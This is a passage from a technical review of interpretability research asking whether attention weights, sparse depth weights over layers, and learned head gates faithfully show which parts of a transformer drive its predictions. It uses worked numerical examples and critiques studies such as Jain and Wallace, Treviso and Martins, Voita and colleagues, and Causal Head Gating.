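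That is a reasonable conclusion about words, but the experiment does not test whether the weights are faithful to the model that produced them. An adversarial LSTM might move the information about "waste" into the vector for "was" and then attend to "was". Its weights would correctly show which vector it used but would be useless to a network that processes each word alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter's poster for the paper lists working well without context as one of three conditions that faithful weights should meet. Depth weights cannot meet this condition, because a layer's output cannot be computed without the layers that feed it.

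In a later AIhub summary, *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe warned against any single verdict on attention and recommended testing each task and model. Kadem and Zheng similarly hold, in their review of the debate, that attention provides part of the explanation and that interventions are needed to establish which part.

### Recent evidence from transformers

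The 2019 experiments used models that few people would build today, so it matters whether attention weights and interventions still give conflicting results in transformers. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) reports a clear example of such a conflict in number theory. Konda trained 50 small transformers to classify elliptic curves, defined by equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, as rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many). The input for each curve was a list of 128 numbers. The number at each prime position depends on how many solutions the equation has modulo that prime, and the numbers at prime positions determine the rest.

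The models were about 99% accurate. Konda took the most typical one and patched the vector at one position from a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve, averaging the results over 200 pairs. The effect is the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch restores. These are some of the results, with the attention that one head in the first layer gave to each position:

| Position | Rank by patching | Patching effect | Attention |
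|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 3 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | outside the top ten | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

This head gave almost no attention to the prime with the largest effect, and it gave the most attention in the table to 11, which had very little effect. Attention was accurate at a coarser level. In 198 of the 200 first-layer heads across all the models, prime positions received more attention than composite ones, as expected if the primes determine everything else. Javadov's depth weights were also accurate only at a coarse level.

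The patching ranking may also be misleading, so the case is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Konda also studied individual neurons and found that three of the five most informative ones weighted the primes almost exactly in the order of $\log(p)/p$, which is about twice as large for 11 as for 31. The number at position 11 should therefore matter to these neurons, even though patching it had almost no average effect. Konda's measure can be positive or negative, so large effects in opposite directions may have cancelled over the 200 pairs. The head's high weight on 11 may have been more accurate than the patching result implies.

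Attention and patching can also identify the same layer as important. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) covers 45 models in which one of two attention layers concentrated on a few tokens and the other spread its attention widely. Patching the output of the concentrated layer restored much of the difference between two inputs, and patching the other layer restored almost none. This was true whether the concentrated layer came first (31 models) or second (14 models). Comparing the layers' attention over tokens therefore identifies which layer mattered, but this comparison doesn't use a weight that a later layer gave to an earlier one.

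In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights of trained language models by adding a constant to the pre-softmax score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark. This raised the attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%, but it didn't help GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A larger Llama model seemed to get worse, though with only two random seeds, and in a fourth model losses at longer distances cancelled out small gains at short ones. They concluded that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of how much attention they receive.

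The experiment is weak evidence on faithfulness. Training has already adjusted the weights to predict text well, so one would not expect extra attention to help even if the original weights described the model perfectly. Altering a faithful weight should change the output, but not necessarily improve it. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away.

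In Dangal and Shakya's comparison of two models on a recall task, the model that kept more attention on distant tokens recalled them better. With a fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. OPT's attention also declined less with distance, which weakens their use of the comparison as evidence against attention as an explanation.

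### Fewer sources, but overlapping ones

Attention over layers has far fewer sources than attention over text, and each layer's output depends on the outputs of earlier layers. Both differences affect these arguments.

With fewer sources, it is harder to find different weights that give the same result. In the worked example, the normalised mix of A, B and C was (1, 1). Giving all the weight to B produces the same vector, so every later computation would be unchanged. This is possible only because there are three sources and only two coordinates. A read in a 24-layer model with full Attention Residuals has at most 49 sources, and each vector has about a thousand coordinates. Unless some sources are combinations of others, every set of weights gives a different mix.

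Jain and Wallace's objection therefore applies less to a sublayer, which reads its mix along thousands of directions, than to a classifier that reduces a text to one number. It still applies to the margin between "Rome" and "Paris" at the final read, because many different mixes could give the same margin. It is also stronger when sources are nearly copies of each other, like the running totals that Luo and colleagues studied, because moving weight from one copy to another barely changes the mix.

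The overlap between sources is the more serious problem. Every source except the embedding contains information from earlier ones, so attention over depth is closer to attention over a BiLSTM, where the weights did poorly as explanations, than to attention in models that processed each word separately. Because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, the likely error is to credit later layers with what earlier layers computed.

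How much harm this does depends on what an auditor wants to know. In the BiLSTM, the mistake was to treat the weight on a vector as the weight on the word at that position. An auditor who treats the weight on layer 12's output as credit for layer 12 makes the same mistake. An auditor who asks only which outputs the last sublayer used avoids it, but Serrano and Smith asked that question and found the weights an unreliable guide.

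The analogy is imperfect because each layer in the published form of Attention Residuals contributes only its own output, not a running total, so the sources may overlap less than the vectors of a BiLSTM. Comparing early and late reads in the same model could show how much the overlap matters. The sources for early reads have passed through fewer layers, so if mixing makes weights misleading, depth weights should agree better with ablation in early reads. Javadov's figures cannot be used to test this because they include no weights by depth.

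## Does making the weights sparse make them more faithful?

Sparse weights are more faithful than dense ones in one respect, because a weight of exactly zero guarantees that a sublayer's input contains nothing directly from that source. But a zero weight doesn't show that the source was irrelevant to the output. Studies of sparse attention over words disagree about whether sparsity makes attention a better explanation. No one appears to have published a causal test of a model that learns sparse weights over depth, so almost everything below carries over from attention over tokens or follows from the mathematics.

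### Softmax, sparsemax and top-k

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement for softmax that can return exact zeros. Sparsemax takes a list of scores $z$ and finds the closest list of non-negative numbers that sums to one:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p} \lVert p - z \rVert^2, \qquad p_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

The solution subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

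$$p_i = \max(0,\, z_i - \tau), \qquad \tau = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} z_j - 1}{|S|},$$

where $S$ is the set of sources that keep some weight. To find $S$, one sorts the scores from high to low. The $k$-th source belongs to $S$ if $1 + k z_{(k)}$ is greater than the sum of the $k$ highest scores.

In the earlier example, sources A, B and C had scores of 0.933, 0.240 and −0.859, which softmax turned into weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. B keeps a nonzero weight because $1 + 2 \times 0.240 = 1.480$ is greater than $0.933 + 0.240 = 1.173$. C's weight becomes zero because $1 - 3 \times 0.859 = -1.577$ is less than 0.314, the sum of all three scores. The threshold is therefore $(1.173 - 1)/2 = 0.087$, and subtracting it from the scores of A and B gives them weights of 0.85 and 0.15.

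Softmax and sparsemax are two members of a family called α-entmax. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, used it in translation models, with the formula

$$p_i = \max\big(0,\, (\alpha - 1) z_i - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 2 gives sparsemax, and letting it approach 1 gives softmax. Values in between, such as 1.5, can also produce zeros. Designers still use this family of functions; *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), for example, applies it to long texts.

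Top-k selection is cruder. It keeps the $k$ sources with the highest scores, drops the rest, and usually applies softmax to what remains. The table compares the methods on the same scores. The last column is the readout after normalisation, which measures how strongly the mix favours "Rome" over "Paris":

| Method | A | B | C | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
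| Top-2, then softmax | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sparsemax | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.12 |

All three sparse methods drop C, the source that contributed three quarters of the original readout. A model trained with sparse weights from the start would learn different outputs and scores, so it would not necessarily lose the answer this way. But its zero weights would describe only that model and would not show which sources a dense model had been using.

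A zero weight also means something different under each method. Sparsemax gives C zero weight because its score is below the threshold of 0.087, and C would regain some weight if its score rose above that. Top-2 gives C zero weight because two other sources scored higher, so C would need to score above B's 0.240 to regain any. Top-2 also keeps exactly two sources on every input. If A's score were 2, sparsemax would give A all the weight, while top-2 would still give B 0.15.

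The number of zero weights depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. In Attention Residuals, normalisation gives every key the same length, so the length of the query sets the scale. Doubling the query in the example makes sparsemax give all the weight to A. Dividing it by four gives all three sources some weight (0.54, 0.37 and 0.09). Counting zeros therefore partly measures the length the query reached in training.

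Training could also make some zeros persist for no good reason. Martins and Astudillo show that the derivative of sparsemax is zero for every source outside $S$, so a source with no weight on a token gets no training signal through that weight. This might be less of a problem in a sparse version of Attention Residuals, because the query would start at zero, which gives every source an equal share. All tokens would also share the query, so a source that has no weight on one token could regain it through training on tokens where it still has weight.

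Correia and colleagues let each head learn its own $\alpha$. Most heads became denser early in training, and some later turned sparse, but many were still fully dense in the finished model. Forcing every read to be sparse may therefore reduce performance somewhat, although on four translation tasks the sparse models scored about as well as the softmax model or slightly better.

### What a zero proves

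If the last read used sparsemax and gave layer 12 zero weight on the Colosseum prompt, masking layer 12 out of that read would change nothing. Even the other weights would stay the same, because the threshold depends only on the scores of sources with nonzero weight. With softmax, masking a source with a weight of 0.001 still changes the mix and raises every other weight slightly. *EntmaxKV* (2026) uses this difference to generate text faster by skipping tokens with zero entmax weight, which leaves an attention head's output exact.

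This guarantee holds, but only for removing one source from one read at one token position. If an experimenter patches in layer 12's output from another prompt, its score may rise above the threshold, and the patch will then have an effect even though masking had none. The original output still played a part in the read, because the model computed the low score from it. A sublayer could in principle use a source as a signal, drawing on it for some prompts and switching to other sources when that signal is missing.

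The guarantee also doesn't cover indirect routes. Suppose the last read gives A, B and C weights of 0, 0.7 and 0.3, but C comes from a layer that reads A. As in the earlier example, that layer writes (−3, 9) normally and (9, 0) without A. With the weights held fixed, removing A cuts the normalised readout from 1.41 to 0.29, so the answer depends heavily on A even though its weight in the last read is exactly zero.

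An auditor would have to find a zero on every route from a layer to the output to rule out any effect of that layer, including routes through other tokens, because attention heads copy information between positions. This may be rare. In the maps that Chen and colleagues published, most of the weight lay on the output immediately before the reading sublayer. If a sparse model always kept some weight there, an unbroken chain would connect every sublayer to the final prediction, and zeros elsewhere could never rule out a layer.

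A non-zero weight proves even less. It shows only that the sublayer had access to a vector, which may have contributed nothing to the answer or opposed it. Sparsity reduces the number of sources to check, but each remaining source still needs checking.

### Sparse attention as a selector of words

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) found sparse attention useful for explaining text classifiers. It treats explanation as communication. An explainer passes on a few words from a text, without their order, and a reader who sees only those words guesses the classifier's decision. The score is the share of correct guesses. The reader was usually a simple linear classifier and sometimes a person.

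Softmax attention gives every word some weight, so someone has to decide how many words the explainer passes to the reader. With sparse attention, the explainer can pass on exactly the words with non-zero weight. On short film reviews (SST), a sparsemax classifier selected 2.6 words on average, and the reader recovered its verdict 85.2% of the time. On longer reviews (IMDb), it selected 13 words, and the reader recovered its verdict 93.2% of the time. Choosing a fixed number of words in advance gave about the same scores.

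Treviso and Martins warn against comparing 85.2% with the 84.2% that the five most attended words achieved for a softmax classifier, because scores are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier. They compared attention with rival methods on the softmax classifier. On the short reviews, attention scored 84.2%, repeated erasure of the most attended word 80.1%, and gradients 79.4%. These results support attention in general but aren't evidence for making it sparse.

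A high score also doesn't require a faithful explanation. On news topics, ten random words were enough for a score of 92.4%, because almost any part of a news story reveals its subject. In another experiment, after the classifier was finished, a separate network learned to choose words while training alongside the reader. On IMDb reviews, people recovered the softmax classifier's verdict from this network's words 96.8% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the words the classifier attended to most. The network's training included a term meant to keep it close to the classifier's reasoning, but the network was not part of the computation that produced the verdict. Treviso and Martins describe communication success as a criterion of plausibility.

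They also argue that selective attention is more faithful by construction, since the weights used to explain a decision also help produce it. This is true for the vectors entering the attention layer. But if the network processes the whole text before that layer, the vector at "was" may contain information about "waste", so a zero weight on "waste" does not show that the word had no influence.

### Sparse attention and influential words

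In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention identifies the words a prediction depends on. They trained BiLSTMs and transformers on both sets of film reviews and on the hockey and baseball posts from Jain and Wallace's study. To vary the sparsity, they used an adjustable version of sparsemax in which a larger $\lambda$ sets more weights to zero. They measured each word's importance by computing gradients and by deleting the word.

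The weights agreed notably better with the importance of the internal vectors than with that of the words at the same positions. On the IMDb reviews, agreement with word importance fell as $\lambda$ increased. The paper concludes that sparse attention may identify influential internal vectors but does not identify a small set of influential inputs.

Part of that decline may come from the measure, a version of Kendall's tau called tau-b. Words with zero weight all tie for last place, and ties lower the best score that the weights can reach. If the importance scores have no ties, the maximum is

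$$\tau_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{share of word pairs not tied in weight}}.$$

When 13 of the 179 words in a review have non-zero weights, only 14% of word pairs are untied, so tau-b can't exceed 0.37 even with perfect agreement. With softmax weights, it can reach 1. We should therefore expect some of the drop in correlation from the zeros alone. Ties also limit tau-b for attention over depth, where the maximum is 0.76 with three non-zero weights among nine sources.

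Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention encourages the model to spread each word's information over more internal vectors. Their own figures give this little support. They computed how evenly the input words influence each internal vector, on a scale where 0 means that a single word has all the influence and 1 means that every word has the same amount:

| Model | Attention | IMDb | Hockey or baseball | SST |
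|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM | Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer | Softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The mixing was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons, but these differences are mostly within the variation between examples, so sparsity probably changed little. The table shows that the vectors were heavily mixed with either kind of attention.

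Another of the paper's results appears to have the wrong sign. The reported correlations between $\lambda$ and how evenly importance is spread over the input words range from −0.41 to −0.94. Since a larger $\lambda$ means sparser attention, a negative correlation should mean that importance became more concentrated as attention became sparser, but the paper concludes the opposite. Either the sign or the conclusion must be wrong, so this result shouldn't count as evidence for either side. The main finding, that sparse attention does not isolate a small core of influential words, still stands because importance remained widely spread at every setting.

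### Why the verdicts differ

Treviso and Martins ask whether someone can recover the prediction from the selected words, while Meister and colleagues ask whether the prediction depended on those words. A reader who sees "waste" will guess that a review is negative whether or not the classifier used that word, so the two studies can both be right about attention over text.

Only the question about dependence makes much sense for depth, because layer numbers, unlike words, mean nothing to a reader without the model. Nobody could guess the output "Rome" from knowing that the model read layers 4, 12 and 20.

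The negative result of Meister and colleagues also applies only partly to depth weights. Their weights were a poor guide to which words mattered but a better guide to which internal vectors did, and the sources in a depth-weighted read are internal vectors. If the pattern holds, sparse depth weights should be a fair guide to which outputs a sublayer used, but a poor guide to which layers produced the information in those outputs.

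Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence from ablation in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, which studied 64 attention heads in a transformer that summarises news articles. When heads were removed one at a time from the model with softmax attention, only one made a significant difference to the summaries, and it had been specially trained to copy words from the article. With sparsemax in most of the model, nine heads each made a significant difference, so sparse attention seemed to give individual heads more distinct roles.

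They then kept training the model with a penalty that encouraged it to shut down heads. The sparse model could lose 43 of its 64 heads without much harm, compared with 34 in the softmax model, although one would expect it to have fewer dispensable heads. The eight heads in the decoder's top layer had kept softmax and all survived, so the 43 came from the 56 sparse heads. A head can evidently matter when it is removed suddenly and still be replaceable once the rest of the model has time to adapt. These results are about the importance of whole heads, so they don't show whether the weights inside a head became more faithful.

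### Choosing between near-copies

Depth adds a difficulty that is less severe for words, because the running totals at neighboring layers can be very similar. In an ordinary residual stream, the total after layer 12 is the total after layer 11 plus layer 12's output. If all outputs had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the cosine between the totals after $i$ and $i+1$ outputs would be $\sqrt{i/(i+1)}$, which is 0.71 for the first two totals and 0.98 by the time 24 outputs have accumulated.

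Suppose two sources $v_1$ and $v_2$ are almost the same vector $v$. Then

$$a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 \approx (a_1 + a_2)\, v,$$

and the loss depends almost entirely on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.6 and 0, 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 and 0.3 all give nearly the same prediction. If a method favours zeros, it will choose between the first two pairs, and the data give it hardly any reason to prefer either. Small accidents, such as the random starting values or the order of the training examples, can then decide which layer gets the credit.

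Statisticians know this problem from the lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |a_i|$ so that many coefficients become zero. If two predictors are identical, the error depends only on $a_1 + a_2$, and so does the penalty when both coefficients have the same sign. Every such way of dividing a given total between them is then equally good. If the predictors are only nearly identical, noise can determine the choice, and the lasso may keep one predictor in one sample and the other in the next. A penalty on $a_1^2 + a_2^2$ would favour an equal division.

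Treviso and Martins compare sparse attention with the lasso's penalty, and the comparison works for the zeros. But sparsemax treats ties differently. Expanding the square in its definition shows that it maximises

$$p \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert p \rVert^2,$$

and the second term favours equal shares, like the squared penalty. Martins and Astudillo prove that two sparsemax weights never differ by more than their scores do. For softmax, the limit is half the difference in scores. Attention Residuals compute scores from the sources themselves, so near-copies get nearly equal scores and would share the weight under sparsemax too.

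An arbitrary choice becomes likely when the scores are free parameters that training can move separately, when the query is very long, or when the designer uses top-k. The table gives the weights of three sources with scores of 1.00, 0.98 and 0, where the first two are near-copies:

| Method | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Sparsemax | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
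| Sparsemax, query 50 times as long | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the first two scores swap on the next prompt, the last two methods give all the weight to layer 12 instead. The mix barely changes, but an auditor reading the map would conclude that the model had switched layers. The adjustable sparsity of Meister and colleagues has the same effect as a longer query, because setting $\lambda$ amounts to dividing every score by $1 - \lambda$. Making the weights sparser can therefore make them less stable just when the map seems to point most clearly to one layer.

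Ablation might not reveal the mistake. If the experimenter masks layer 11 and recomputes the weights, layer 12 takes its place and the output hardly changes. This would suggest that layer 11 contributed nothing, even though it had received all the weight. The model actually needed the information that both layers share.

### Are the sources near-copies in practice?

Whether sparse weights are more faithful depends on what a design treats as a source. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo and colleagues report that the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers, which they attribute to sources being near-copies of one another. When each source held only a change, the largest weight was about 0.6. Both figures come from softmax weights, so neither model had exact zeros.

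The comparison changed two things at once, because the sharper model also added its mix to the ordinary residual stream. That addition alone could sharpen the weights. A sublayer that already receives every earlier output can put its extra weight on one of them, whereas a sublayer that receives only the mix has to spread its weight over everything it needs. Su's measurements fit this explanation. In a model that replaces the stream with a mix of separate outputs, the last read drew on an effective 19 of 49 sources, so separate outputs evidently don't guarantee sharp weights.

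The paper's description of the flat weights as "near-uniform" is also too strong. The model had 28 layers with one source per layer, so equal weights would be 0.036 each. A largest weight of 0.2 is more than five times that.

The explanation also depends on Luo and colleagues' description of the original design's sources as running totals, which conflicts with the design's published equations and, as noted earlier, with their own pseudocode. González-Martínez and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both restate the design with the embedding and individual sublayer outputs as its sources. If the tested model followed the pseudocode, with one block per layer, each completed source contained a single layer's output, so near-copies of a running total cannot explain the flat weights.

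The version they tested also performed differently from the original. It did worse than ordinary residuals at a billion parameters, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 31.8 compared with 29.7, and at 7.6 billion. Chen and colleagues found that Attention Residuals improved on ordinary residuals at every size they tried. The training set-ups differed, so the different results do not prove that the designs were different, but they are another reason not to treat 0.2 as a fact about Attention Residuals in general.

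Two models can predict text almost equally well even when one has a map with eight times as many entries as the other. In the experiments with block size, the 533-million-parameter model using separate changes had a perplexity of 31.23 when each read had three sources, and 31.18 when depth was divided more finely and each read had 25.

### Layer mixes as probes

Researchers can freeze an ordinary transformer and train an ELMo-style mix of its hidden states to predict something such as a word's part of speech. This setup meets all the conditions for an arbitrary choice of layer, because the hidden states are running totals and each layer's score is a free parameter. With sparse weights, one training run might select layer 11 and another layer 12, even if both runs predict equally well.

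Two checks that take little compute would show whether the weights reflect a choice between interchangeable layers. A researcher can retrain the mix from several random seeds to see whether the same layers keep their weight, and can train a separate probe on each layer alone. If layers 11 and 12 do equally well alone but the mix gives all its weight to one of them, the weight reflects such a choice.

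Even a stable mix would measure something other than which depth produced the output, which is what an auditor wants to know. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) separated the features that make a concept readable from those that determine the next token. They used an auxiliary network that rewrites the MLPs' computation as a small number of active features. For each prompt, they traced which features raised a probe's score and which raised the logit of the predicted token, then removed the features that appeared in only one list.

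These are their results for two concepts in a small Gemma model:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Token changed | Truthfulness score | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only relevant to the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only relevant to the token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |

Removing most of the toxicity information that the probe detected changed none of the model's predictions, but the same kind of removal for truthfulness changed a quarter of the tokens. A layer mix trained to detect toxicity would favour layers where toxicity is easy to detect, and removing that information from those layers might not change the output.

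The study also suggests a way around near-copies, which is to find the layer where a concept's score rises most over the previous layer. If the probe uses the same direction at both layers, that rise is exactly what the new layer's output adds along the direction, even when the two layers' totals are almost identical. The toxicity score rose most at layer 22 and the truthfulness score at layer 14.

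### A case where concentration and patching agreed

The 45 models in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* are the most favourable example, since patching identified the layer with concentrated attention. The paper calls this layer sparse only because its softmax weights were further from uniform than the other layer's, and none of them had to be zero.

The models had two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters. They learned to predict tokens in groups of three, where one token stood for a hidden cause and the other two for its effects. Patching both attention layers restored no more of the difference between two inputs than patching only the layer with concentrated attention. The other layer, whose attention was widely spread, therefore seems to have added nothing that helped tell the inputs apart. This is probably because it averaged over up to 240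 tokens, which would blur any information about the current group.

This counts in favour of concentrated weights, but there are only two layers, and the weights are over tokens, not depth. The concentrated pattern also depended only on the tokens' positions, not their content. Like Javadov's control with a deterministic schedule of depth weights, it could show an important route without explaining any particular answer.

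The attention weights also did not capture a large part of the effect. Patching only the skip connection, the part of the residual stream that bypasses the attention sublayer, restored 47% of the difference between the inputs. An ordinary residual stream has no learned weight on the skip connection, so any map of the weights would omit nearly half of what distinguished the inputs.

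## Do learned gates and sparse connections find the heads that matter?

Researchers fit learned gates by switching attention heads off, so the gates usually find a set of heads that is enough for a task. Other sets may also be enough, so a closed gate doesn't show that the head is unused. Making a model's connections sparse shrinks the set but also changes the model, so different heads may matter afterwards. All of this evidence comes from heads, neurons and tokens. No one appears to have published a study of gates on the sources that a model mixes using depth weights.

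### Why a gate differs from a weight

A gate is a learned number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a component's output. In a model with depth weights, a researcher could give one to each source:

$$h = \sum_i g_i\, a_i v_i.$$

The gate $g_i$ and the depth weight $a_i$ both scale $v_i$, but their values are set differently. Training adjusts the depth weights together with every other parameter to improve text prediction. Gradient descent makes these adjustments based on the effect of using slightly more or less of a source, not the effect of removing it entirely. To fit gates, researchers typically freeze the trained model and adjust only the gates, with a penalty for each one that stays open. A gate then stays open only if closing it would harm the prediction by more than the penalty.

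In the worked example, A, B and C had depth weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the other outputs fixed, closing A's gate raises the normalised readout from 1 to 1.41, so A is removed even without a penalty. Closing B's gate as well lowers the readout only to 1.34, so a modest penalty removes B too and leaves only C, the source with the smallest weight.

The gates have identified the source that the weights did not show. But C alone favours "Rome" more strongly than the complete model did. Gates fitted to get an answer right will select whatever best produces that answer, which can differ from what the model was doing.

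### Pruning heads in 2019

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put gates on the 48 heads in the encoder of a translation model, which is the part that reads the source sentence. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained the model normally.
2. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$, which was the same for every sentence.
3. They wanted to penalise the number of open gates, but a count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. They therefore drew each gate at random from a distribution over 0 to 1 that can return exactly 0 or exactly 1, and penalised the expected number of non-zero gates.
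4. They continued training with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big).$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was either almost always open or almost always closed, so Voita and colleagues could delete the closed heads. On English–Russian news, they deleted 38 of the 48 heads and lost 0.15 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, they could keep just 4 heads and lose no more than 0.25 points.

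They also checked whether a head's attention weights reveal its importance. They called a head confident if it usually gave most of its attention to one token, and they measured importance by tracing the model's top logit back through the network. Confidence and importance agreed fairly well. The one clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which attended to the rarest words in the sentence and had low confidence, so a search for sharp attention alone would have missed it.

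The decoder stayed fixed so that it could not take over the work of the deleted encoder heads. But the encoder kept training while its gates closed, so its remaining heads could take over that work, as in the summarisation model of Baan and colleagues. The 38 closed gates therefore show which heads the encoder can learn to do without, which may include heads the original encoder relied on.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. When they removed the 96 encoder heads of their translation model one at a time, only 8 removals changed BLEU significantly, and half of those raised it. Most layers also worked about as well with a single head, but cutting the last encoder-decoder attention layer to one head lowered BLEU by more than 13 points.

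Removing many heads at once did much more harm than these results suggest. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of all heads from their translation model, and about 40% from BERT, before performance dropped noticeably. Many heads were dispensable only while others remained. When Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the encoder's self-attention heads, BLEU fell from 36 to around 30. Voita and colleagues removed nearly the same share with almost no loss in performance. The models and data differed, but Voita and colleagues' retraining probably explains much of the gap.

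To choose the order of removal, Michel and colleagues scored each head by how sensitive the loss $L$ is to its gate:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| o_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_h(x)} \right|,$$

where $o_h(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$. The absolute value prevents positive and negative effects on different inputs from cancelling. This order worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone, which is surprising because the second ranking comes from real ablations. A head's effect in an intact model is evidently a poor guide to its effect once many others have gone.

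The same formula works for depth, with $a_i v_i$ in place of the head's output. In the worked example, using the normalised readout in place of the loss, the derivatives are −0.5 for A, 0 for B and +0.5 for C. The gradient therefore correctly predicts the direction of all three removal effects (+0.41, 0 and −0.72), including the effect of normalisation that direct logit attribution did not capture. It underestimates the effect of removing C because it measures only the first small step of closing a gate.

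### A mask for each input and layer

The gates of 2019 were the same for every sentence, so they could not explain a particular output. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, which computes a new mask for each input and masks input tokens rather than heads. At each layer, a small classifier reads the hidden states up to that depth and predicts which tokens can be replaced with a learned neutral vector. Training rewards the classifier for masking as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's prediction close to the original.

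De Cao and colleagues work layer by layer to avoid what they call hindsight bias. Someone who searches for removable words after seeing the model's answer may find that the model still labels a review "negative" without most of its text. The model may still have used those words, because its early layers did not yet contain the information needed to identify them as unnecessary. If the classifier can discard a word using only layer 3, then layer 3 already contains the information needed to discard it.

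DiffMask shows which layers contain enough information to identify the words that matter, but not which layer produced the answer. Like a probe, its classifier may also infer that a word is dispensable even if the model never used that fact.

### Causal Head Gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) applies gates to modern language models and keeps all the original parameters frozen. Each head gets one gate between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the gates to minimise the model's loss on a task dataset. A gate near 1 would be ambiguous by itself, because the head might be necessary or it might make no difference, in which case nothing would push its gate down.

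Nam and colleagues resolve this by fitting the gates twice from a common starting point. One fit adds a slight pressure to open every gate, giving $G^+$, and the other adds a slight pressure to close every gate, giving $G^-$. A head's role follows from the two results:

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: helps with the task | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering: harms the task | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
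| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

(The paper's text gives a different formula for irrelevance, $G^- \times (1 - G^+)$. That would be close to zero for a head that follows both pressures, so the formula in the table must be the intended one.)

They ran this on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks in syntax, common sense and mathematics, and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. As a check, they took the model gated by $G^+$ and switched off heads in order of each score. The log-probability of the right answer fell when they switched off facilitating heads, hardly changed for irrelevant ones, and rose for interfering ones until none were left. This result was likely because the gates were fitted using the same kind of intervention, but a depth weight isn't guaranteed to predict an intervention's effect.

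In a second, more independent check, Nam and colleagues used activation patching to find heads that carry out particular steps in word-pair and pattern-completion tasks. These heads had much higher facilitation scores than the rest when each head's score was its best from 10 or 20 separate fits.

The need for a best score points to the main weakness. The four models agreed closely on how many heads had each role in a given task, but different fits of the same model disagreed about which heads those were. The ranges below cover the four models, and a head counts as facilitating if its score is at least 0.5:

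| Task | Facilitating heads, overall | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

If each of the ten fits on the syntax task had picked 25.6% of the heads at random, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating in at least one fit and almost none in all ten. The fits are therefore more consistent than chance, but far from identifying a single set of heads.

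Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that overlap little and are each enough for the task. This redundancy could produce these results. Suppose either of two heads can supply a piece of information. The pressure to open gates keeps both heads, while the pressure to close them keeps only one. That head is then classed as facilitating and the other, equally capable head as irrelevant, and the two may swap labels with another seed.

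Imprecise fitting could also make roles vary, so the table alone doesn't prove that many different sets of heads are sufficient. To test this, one could run the model with only the heads from one fit, then with only those from another, and check whether both versions do the task. Either way, an auditor who fits gates once gets a partly arbitrary list. The heads that stay open in every fit are the safer finding, and for mathematics they make up a sizeable part of the model.

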